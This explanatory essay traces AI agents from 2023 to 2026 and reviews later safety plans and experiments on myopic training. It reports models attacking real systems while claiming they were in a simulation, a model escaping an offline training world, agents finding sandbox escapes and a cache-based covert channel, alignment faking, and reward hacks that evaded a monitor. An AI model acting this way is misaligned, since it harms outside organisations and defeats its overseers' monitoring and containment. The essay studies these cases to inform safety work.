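In August 2022 Karnofsky advised his fictional company to avoid giving its AI systems unnecessary autonomy. In March 2023 OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to other software, and by late 2026 developers were selling AI agents that work for days at a time.

### From plugins to agents

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, at first only wrote replies. On 23 March 2023 the company added plugins, which linked it to outside services such as the travel site Expedia and the grocery service Instacart. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that a language model by itself can only produce text, and that another process has to carry out any instructions in the text. Plugins supplied that process, and so added what the 2012 dispute called the "execute" step, which Karnofsky had wanted programmers to leave out.

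A week later, on 30 March, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 model into a simple agent. The user stated a goal, and the program prompted the model for a next step, carried it out, sent back the result and repeated the process. By default, the user had to approve each step, but a "continuous mode" removed this requirement. AutoGPT showed how little code an agent needs, but GPT-4 was too weak for long projects. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), it could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about four minutes.

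Programming was the first field in which companies sold agents as workers. The start-up Cognition introduced Devin, a software engineering agent, in March 2024, and the coding platform Replit released Replit Agent that September. A computer can check much of this work by running the code, which also makes programming well suited to outcome-based training.

Anthropic extended agents to ordinary software on 22 October 2024 with a feature called computer use, which let its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model view screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) names Cognition and Replit among the first companies to try it, on tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer skills on which people generally score 70 to 75%. Google and Microsoft also put agents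 into limited release around the end of 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*.

Three of the best-known products followed between January and July 2025:

- On 23 January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, which used its own web browser to run errands. In the demonstration that Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) describes, a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten grocery list and asked Operator to buy everything on it.
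- On 24 February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands.
- On 17 July 2025 OpenAI built Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent.

By November 2026 a single agent could manage a large team of others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The model scored 89.3% on part of a newer version of OSWorld. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher than it on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, so customers had more than one such agent to choose from.

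### Limits on use at launch and afterwards

Most of these products launched with limits on use, and the developers later loosened some of them or made them optional.

| Product | Limit at launch | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's browsing plugin, March 2023 | Could fetch web pages but not submit forms | From January 2025, OpenAI's Operator filled in forms and placed orders |
| ChatGPT's code interpreter, March 2023 | Ran code in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) without internet access | Codex, an OpenAI coding agent launched in May 2025 with a similar limit, let users switch internet access on from June 2025 |
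| Operator, January 2025 | Asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email, required close supervision on email and financial sites, and declined banking transactions | ChatGPT agent, which replaced it in July 2025, still asked for approval before purchases |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Asked permission before changing files or running commands | An optional auto mode lets it proceed without asking, while automatic filters block actions that look dangerous |

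In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI presented the code interpreter's limit as provisional, acknowledging that cutting off the internet made the sandbox less useful but calling this "the right initial tradeoff". The ban on submitting forms also had a stated safety purpose, since actions such as filling in a form create more opportunities for harm than reading a page does. Operator needed to submit forms to do its job.

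Anthropic left most of the limits on computer use to its customers. Willison (2024) noted on the day of release, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, that developers had to supply the computer the model controlled. So they also decided whether to isolate it and when a person had to approve an action. Anthropic advised them to start with low-risk tasks and published guidance on precautions. During its own training, Anthropic kept the model off the internet, as Karnofsky had suggested for Magma.

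The companies also enforced these limits in different ways. The browsing plugin's software had no way to submit a form, whatever the model wrote. Operator asked before placing an order because OpenAI had trained it to ask. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) states that Operator "should ask for approval" and that no system is flawless. A second model monitored the task for suspicious behaviour and could pause it. Human approval is a limit on use, but in Operator it depended partly on training, as a built-in limit does. A customer therefore cannot be sure that an agent that has always asked for permission will ask the next time.

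The companies gave safety reasons for releasing agents as well as commercial ones. OpenAI wrote that gradual release would let it study how people used plugins and what went wrong. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* makes a more specific argument:

1. Computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, and does not add much to those skills.
2. The models of 2024 were not capable enough to need the stricter safeguards that Anthropic planned for models posing catastrophic risks.
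3. Later models would need those safeguards, and computer use might make their risks worse.
4. It was therefore probably better to introduce the feature early and deal with its problems while the stakes were low.

The argument's first step matches Karnofsky's 2012 view that execution is separate from calculation. But the conclusion follows only for a company that expects to release computer use at some point. It supports releasing the feature sooner rather than later, and does not cover the option of keeping very capable models as advisers. Customers also come to depend on a feature released early, which makes it harder to withdraw when a more dangerous model arrives.

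By late 2026 Anthropic had also limited its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, by subject. When filters flag a request as touching on dangerous biology or cybersecurity, a less capable model often answers instead. Professionals who pass a check can apply for looser settings. This is a form of limited AI, but it targets misuse by customers and does not reduce how long the model may work unsupervised.

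### Longer tasks and paid projects

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's "time horizon" and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

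The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. In February 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

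METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most unsupervised work. If *k* is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 6 hours 45 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An owner who needs 99% reliability still has to check nearly everything. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so an experienced user can learn which jobs to leave to it.

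METR's original tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which few jobs have. Its November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work by testing agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The later scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the last four models, from Anthropic.

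| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 stronger "scaffolding", the program that supplies a model with tools and runs it step by step. An assessment of a model's danger at release may not hold later, because someone can make the same model a more capable agent without retraining it.

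### The work that people still steer

People remained heavily involved in the work of the companies that build these agents. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. The two companies counted different things, and Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, so these figures can't be used to compare how much work each company had handed over to AI.

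In autumn 2026, the outside evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that AI mainly assisted their research and did not advance it fully autonomously. METR saw signs, however, that autonomous work would soon matter more. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Readers cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

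OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of research tasks agents completed alone rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

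If agents complete slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon at OpenAI is about three hours or less, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real workplaces. The gap is a good reason not to apply the 27-hour figure to office work. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, since success rates at OpenAI at least doubled in seven months.

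Going by the reasons developers gave, these figures mostly reflect agents that were not yet good enough to work without people, rather than a choice to limit them for safety. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often needed close supervision because work that looked finished contained serious mistakes. This supervision also provides some safety, but it will shrink as the agents improve unless a company decides to keep it.

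### Models that entered outside systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. All four happened during hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public products.

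Anthropic reported three of the cases on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It discovered the fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious. Other companies also disclosed incidents, and OpenAI tightened the containment of its models later in the year.

Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they were using was simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. It now identified the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness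 to cause harm to finish a task.

The evidence came partly from rerunning the models from points in the original records with the details changed. The three models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. Making it clearer that they were real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
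- An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. In most reruns it carried on, so this may have been luck.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no aim beyond the assigned task. These were therefore not cases of scheming, the main danger Karnofsky had wanted short-sighted systems to prevent. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The models did harm while pursuing their assigned tasks, so a system that cared only about finishing its current task could have done the same.

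The incidents also complicate Karnofsky's case for keeping systems from detecting whether they are being tested. A system that cannot tell a test from reality may treat a real situation as a test, and in these incidents the models used a false description of their surroundings to justify continuing. This confusion cannot fully explain their behavior, since Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real.

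Anthropic then tested which of its safeguards would have worked. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The filters in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

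Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, but that Claude should behave well even when such isolation fails. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Many commercial agents also need internet access to work, so their developers have to rely on training, monitoring and narrower permissions instead of isolation.

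## What later safety plans say about limiting AI, 2024 to 2026

Two years after Karnofsky's nearcast, safety researchers and AI companies began to publish plans of their own. Agents were becoming products by then, and most of the planners took it for granted that the AI they had to make safe would be an agent. Five documents show what happened to each limit on the 2022 list:

- Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, would need to achieve for superhuman AI to go well. Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic.
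- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a minimum plan for very fast AI progress in January 2025.
- Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay also by Bowman, proposes ways to catch and fix a model whose training has gone wrong.
- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safeguards that the company had in place by November of that year.
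- Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) lists rules for the behaviour of the company's own models.

These five documents are a small sample, and because Bowman wrote two of them, their agreement counts for less than it would if each had a different author. Bowman and Hobbhahn gave personal views, and Bowman expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. A company may also be using or studying a limit that its plan doesn't mention.

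In the table, "required" means the plan depends on the limit. "Lower priority" means the author wants the limit but puts other measures first. "Mentioned" means the author names it only as an option or research topic, and "rejected" means the author argues against relying on it.

| Limit | Bowman, 2024 | Hobbhahn, 2025 | Anthropic essay, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Microsoft draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
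| Missing knowledge or skills | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned, as a narrower system |
| Myopic or modest aims | Absent | Lower priority | Absent | Absent | Required in part: no expanding its own goals |
| Process-based training | Absent | Absent | Absent, and training includes outcome rewards | Absent | Required in part: breaking a rule counts as failure |
| Little autonomy | Rejected as a general solution | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required in part: must accept correction and shutdown |
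| Containment and other outside safeguards | Required | Required | Lower priority | Required, including no live internet in training | Required |

Built-in limits have almost disappeared from the plans of 2024 and 2025, but all of them include safeguards around the model. These safeguards serve a different purpose from Karnofsky's advice on autonomy, which was that Magma should ask the AI for a guide and have people do the work. The later planners mostly want to let an agent do the work and stop it if it misbehaves.

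### Trustworthy agents in Bowman's checklist

Bowman divided the future into three chapters according to how capable the best models are. In the first, AI cannot yet do everything a remote worker can, and the company prepares. In the second, AI can do everything a remote worker can, and the company has AI systems "do our homework", meaning much of the research needed to make their successors safe. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman listed no tasks for that chapter because he expected the most important decisions to have been made by then.

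Karnofsky had planned a similar sequence, with early systems helping to align later ones, but he hoped that deliberately limited systems could do some of the early work. Bowman planned to use agents for that work. His main method for aligning them was scalable oversight, which helps people judge work they could not judge unaided, and he wanted it to focus on "training trustworthy agents for complex open-ended tasks".

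Bowman did consider whether a company could get by with an AI research assistant that it used only in-house, under heavy monitoring by experts. He thought this possible but said it would leave the company in "a very delicate situation", partly because Anthropic would want to sell such systems soon after it could build them. He therefore said a company should not be satisfied with an alignment method that needs so many constraints, or so much expert attention, that wide release becomes impossible.

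That standard excludes a lot of what Karnofsky proposed, including a system whose every plan needs an expert's judgement. A myopic system could still meet it if myopia barely reduced its usefulness. Karnofsky had accepted that a limited system might be unsuitable for sale, since Magma needed it mainly for security work and alignment research.

Only one built-in limit appears in the checklist. Bowman listed "high-confidence 'nerfing' (i.e., capability deletion)" among several research directions that might contribute to a safety case, which is a report giving evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances. If a company could show that a model cannot break into computers, its safety case would not have to establish that the model would never try to. Karnofsky's example of a system that does not understand human psychology works the same way. But Bowman wanted researchers to pursue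 such work opportunistically, where it could fill a gap in a safety case, and he did not suggest building a class of systems around it.

He was stricter about limits on use:

- A company should surround its models with safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even from a model that is trying to cause it.
- Early in the second chapter, people would probably not trust models with full access to change the company's code and infrastructure.
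- If the company was less than very confident in its safeguards, it might release a model only to carefully vetted partners, or with especially demanding monitoring.
- Before the third chapter, researchers would have to solve alignment completely or solve a related problem such as corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

The last of these drew a long comment under the post. The commenter doubted that anyone would solve alignment perfectly in time and suggested a ceiling on capability instead. Developers would aim for AI that people could trust to take over the hard decisions, ideally somewhat less intelligent than the best human experts but compensating with speed and knowledge. The commenter wanted more than three years to pass before competition forced anyone to build substantially superhuman systems. This is a kind of limited AI, though developers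 could still build any type of system below the ceiling.

Karnofsky's nearcast contains a milder version of the same idea. He advised Magma never to have an untrusted system far more powerful than the systems it understood well, and to consider restricting an AI's ability to build improved successors. That advice doesn't require any of the built-in limits, which may explain why it fits more easily into later plans.

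### Two meanings of transformative AI

Bowman and Karnofsky both planned for transformative AI but defined it differently. Bowman defined it as AI that could serve as a drop-in replacement for people in every job that can be done remotely, including AI research. Karnofsky's definition required systems that could "collectively" automate science and technology.

A laboratory could use one AI system to search the literature, another to propose experiments, a third to analyse the results and a fourth to look for errors, while people choose the questions and run the equipment. If this made science advance many times faster, it could come close to Karnofsky's definition. Bowman's definition requires a drop-in remote worker, which must be able to take a vague assignment from a manager, write to colleagues, notice after a week that the approach is failing and start again. None of the four systems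 could do all of this, and one that could would already be an AI agent.

Anyone who starts from Bowman's definition therefore rules out some limits before weighing them. A narrow system, or one whose goals extend only a few minutes ahead, is not a drop-in worker, even if it is useful. Bowman also assumed that many systems at this level could work mostly on their own for long periods toward large real-world goals.

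The definition concerns what a system *could* do, so a company that owned such a system could still limit its use, for example by allowing it only to write guides.

The difference in wording also does not fully explain the gap. Magma trained its systems on a very wide range of tasks, which tends to produce general systems. Karnofsky's definition allowed for limited systems to contribute, but he never predicted that transformative AI would consist of them.

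Hobbhahn chose a threshold close to Bowman's. He planned for an AI that can replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory with no loss of ability, and his median forecast for it was 2027.

### Hobbhahn's two layers

Hobbhahn named Karnofsky's 2022 list and Bowman's checklist as earlier attempts at a plan. He considered both insufficient for the stakes but acknowledged that neither was meant to be exhaustive. He imagined a company that fully expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will accept a delay of no more than three months. He also assumed that safety research would produce no major breakthrough in time.

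Under these conditions he wanted at least two things. The first was that nobody could steal the model and the model could not copy itself out. The second was that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, was not scheming successfully, because the company would rely on it for safety research. Limited systems had the same role in Karnofsky's plan, as the first AI that people trust with alignment work.

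Hobbhahn sorted the measures into two layers, and compared the plan as a whole to fitting a car with brakes before thinking about airbags. He thought that any plan without the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. That layer consists of:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable, and faithful to the real causes of their behaviour
- monitoring that reasoning and the actions that follow from it
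- safeguards that would work even if the reasoning became unreadable
- a much better understanding of scheming
- thorough testing, and strong physical and computer security

Myopia comes in the second layer, among improvements to ordinary alignment training. Hobbhahn noted that existing methods can make models *less* myopic. Experiments had found models willing to deceive their trainers to preserve the helpful and harmless values they got from earlier training. A model that does this has a long-range aim, since it is trying to influence what it will be like after the next round of training. He wanted much more effort put into keeping models "myopic and corrigible".

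Hobbhahn asks for less than Karnofsky did. In 2022 myopia defined a special kind of system, whereas Hobbhahn described it as a property that general-purpose models already partly have and can lose through careless training. His first layer includes studying how models lose it, along with tests that tempt a model to reveal long-range preferences. He therefore requires a company to be able to detect long-range aims, and considers preventing them desirable but less urgent.

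Hobbhahn's proposal to keep models' reasoning readable resembles process-based training, since both give people something to inspect besides the result. But rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Hobbhahn asked researchers to find out whether such rewards remove unwanted reasoning or merely teach models to hide it. The problem would affect Ought's method, which judges the reasoning steps, more than Karnofsky's, which judges only the finished proposal.

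He suggested that developers accept double the cost for readability in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones. He admitted an inconsistency, because a company that won't wait more than three months might also refuse that expense. Karnofsky's limits also depended on developers having room for extra expense or delay.

### Supporting roles at Google DeepMind and in Carlsmith's work

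Google DeepMind published its own approach in April 2025. The first line of defence is training and oversight that aim to produce an aligned model, and the second is security measures, such as monitoring and access control, in case the first fails. "Safer design patterns" and research on reading a model's internal states have a supporting role. The company also pointed to its experiments with MONA, a form of myopic training, as a way to keep an AI's long-term planning understandable to people. Of the plans from 2024 and 2025, this one comes closest to treating a limit from the 2022 list as a current technical option.

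DeepMind acknowledged that human approval has limits, citing AlphaFold, its program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can. Supervision becomes harder as the gap between AI and human ability widens, so DeepMind planned to use AI to help with oversight. Process-based training also becomes harder to supervise as that gap widens.

In a series of essays and talks on the alignment problem in 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger from superintelligent agents into two conditions, that they have some way to disempower humanity and that they are motivated to take it. These conditions are useful for sorting the 2022 limits. Myopia and process-based training concern a system's motives. Restricted access and missing skills reduce its options without changing its motives, though missing skills, like myopia, come from training. A plan that drops the limits on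 motives therefore needs either another way to produce good ones or considerable confidence in its limits on options.

### Detection in place of limits

In *Putting up Bumpers* Bowman placed his confidence in detection. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. His procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a model that has learned to predict text.
2. Train it to be a "helpful, harmless, and honest agent", using human preferences, judgements by other models and rewards for outcomes.
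3. At several points, audit it with many different methods, such as examining its internal states and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
4. If a warning sign appears, find the probable cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again.
5. When no warning signs remain, release the model and keep monitoring it.

None of these steps limits how far ahead the system plans or how freely it can act. The second step includes rewarding results, which process-based training was meant to avoid. If such a reward teaches the model to cheat, an audit should reveal the cheating, and the company can then fix the reward.

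Karnofsky argued for myopia because he worried that a patient system would pass its tests. Bowman replied that passing all of them at once would be very hard for a system that is not much smarter than people. It would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, hide them from researchers reading its internal states, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones. He knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing could not have caught.

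A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of checks. If each of *n* independent checks misses a misaligned model with probability *q*, and the company makes *k* attempts that all produce misaligned models, then

chance that one gets through = 1 − (1 − *q*^*n*)^*k*.

If *q* is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the chance is about 61% with two checks and ten attempts. With six checks it falls to 0.7%, but it rises to about 7% if the company needs a hundred attempts. Bowman also argued, without numbers, that repeated attempts gradually select for models that evade the checks, and that this matters much more to a company with two or three checks than to one with half a dozen good ones.

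The formula's assumption that the checks fail independently is the weakest part of the argument. In the hacking incidents of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 insisted that its surroundings were simulated, and monitors that later reviewed its reasoning would have accepted the claim too. More monitors prone to the same error would not have helped. Bowman's answer was to combine very different methods and have researchers build deliberately misaligned models to try to defeat those methods.

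Bowman expected his approach to stop working for systems that are substantially superhuman at reasoning. He hoped that by then, AI systems that had passed the earlier checks would be doing much of the safety research. Karnofsky meant his limited systems to provide that first generation of trusted helpers without relying as much on tests. Bowman's method provides more capable helpers, but it requires the company to have caught every dangerous model.

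### OpenAI's offline training

In 2022 Karnofsky briefly suggested that it "might make sense in some cases" to keep systems in training away from direct internet access. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had done this for all of its frontier models.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and extended its monitoring.

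The company also built an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web in which models could practise browsing and using applications. On 20 September a model found a way out of it. OpenAI blamed an error in the settings of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, according to its statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training again and resumed on 1 October.

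During the pause, the company had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, but they did find previously unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate a model from the real computer. They also found a way for isolated agents to communicate through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent encodes a message by changing what is in the cache, and another reads it by measuring how long its own data takes to load.

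Karnofsky had foreseen much of this. His advice on preventing exploits included watching for unexpected channels between AI systems and using advanced AI to find security holes before a hostile system did. OpenAI's experience suggests that his advice about the internet was harder to follow than it sounds. After July the company kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the attacking agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

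OpenAI's rule covers more systems than Karnofsky's suggestion did, but it does less to limit the finished product. In November the company described three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to the public, with a safety review between stages. Isolation matters most during research, when OpenAI is least sure that a model is aligned. As the model gains wider access, the company depends more on alignment and monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that many of these models will power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use applications for customers. OpenAI said that even the training rule would last only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access".

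One version of process-based training had also used a stored copy of the internet to help keep real-world results from shaping the system. OpenAI uses its offline world to let agents practice taking actions.

Training an agent only on stored pages could teach it to act as if its actions were harmless, because during training they cannot hurt an outsider. Mythos 5 justified a real attack by claiming that its surroundings were simulated, which would always be true for a model in offline training. OpenAI monitors for unauthorised access and destructive behaviour during training as well, which should discourage this habit, but no published result shows whether caution learned offline carries over to the live web.

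OpenAI acknowledged that the containment brought significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone would find full separation worthwhile, since it might have to move its research teams into the data centres. But Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

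OpenAI also used delay as a safety measure. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards, and it now requires a safety case before some training can proceed. Neither practice makes a model less capable or agentic, so both are closer to the caution Karnofsky asked of Magma than to his limited systems.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft went further towards limiting the model itself. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports on its 37-page draft code, published on 14 September 2026, which is meant to guide how the company develops its models from 2027. The code describes those models as subordinate, aligned and contained. They must not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers. A list of absolute constraints takes priority over the policies of the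 business that deploys a model, which take priority over its users' wishes.

According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, Microsoft accepts a narrower and safer system in exchange for staying in control. Karnofsky had proposed the same tradeoff for Magma. But most of Microsoft's specific rules match a different part of his nearcast, which lists corrigibility and legibility among the properties Magma should seek in *all* its systems, including the most powerful. The ban on expanding goals is closer to his later idea of unambitious AI.

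Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model that cannot finish a task without breaking a rule has to fail the task. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the code would also require the company's models to treat any violation of it as a failure.

If Microsoft turned this principle into a training reward, no outcome could make up for a violation that reviewers detected, whereas a good enough outcome can outweigh disapproval in the mixture of outcome and approval that Ought described. In the earlier example of the slow program, the honest plan has a measured outcome of 70 and the tampering plan 98. If reviewers detect tampering with probability *d* and then score it 0, the tampering plan's average score is 98 × (1 − *d*), which is below 70 once *d* exceeds about 0.29. Reviewers would not have to catch every case, but training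 would still favour tampering if they caught only one in five.

Microsoft's rules describe limits on use, such as staying contained and accepting shutdown, but the company plans to teach many of them through training. The limits taught this way will be only as reliable as the training, unless Microsoft also builds barriers that hold when a model does not follow them. OpenAI's network perimeter does not depend on the model complying, but people must configure it correctly, as the September escape showed.

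Microsoft published the draft before using it to train any model. The company opened a six-week public consultation and promised a revised version later in the year. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would then use the code in training.

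## Experiments on myopic, process-based and narrow training

Most safety plans published since 2024 leave out the limits that training can build into a system. But researchers have tried several of these limits, usually on small models and often for reasons unrelated to Karnofsky's list.

### Myopia with approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a form of myopic training on simple agents to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A chatbot can do this in one step by flattering its users. MONA targets hacks that need at least two steps. These are harder to catch because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones or lead to situations that no person understands.

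The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In simplified form, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

*r*₀ + *A*.

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the expected rewards for the next two steps, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. *A* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the current step will be later. The overseer may be a person or another AI, and must judge the step without observing what it leads to.

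Under the first formula, a success at step ten reinforces whatever the agent did at step one to prepare for it. Under the second, the preparation earns no reward unless the overseer already thought it was a good idea. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer at every step. This is close to the process-based training that Karnofsky described in 2022, with a precise rule for what may affect the reward.

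The simplest of the three test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in one box, and the camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

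Suppose the honest plan takes 5 steps and the cheating plan takes 12 (numbers chosen here for illustration). The honest plan earns 0.95 and the cheating plan earns 1.88, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to block the camera. For MONA, the researchers based the approval on the reward that a second agent, which pushes in only one box, could expect from each position. A first step towards the hole leaves that agent 4 steps from finishing, which is worth 0.96, while a first step towards the camera leaves it 6 steps away, which is worth 0.94, so MONA favours the step towards the hole. The approval doesn't have to detect the camera trick, because the detour scores lower simply for taking longer.

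The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps:

- In the programming task, the model first wrote tests for a piece of code, then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. For example, it might check only that an empty list gives zero, then write code that always returns zero. MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.
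- In the loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, whereas the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

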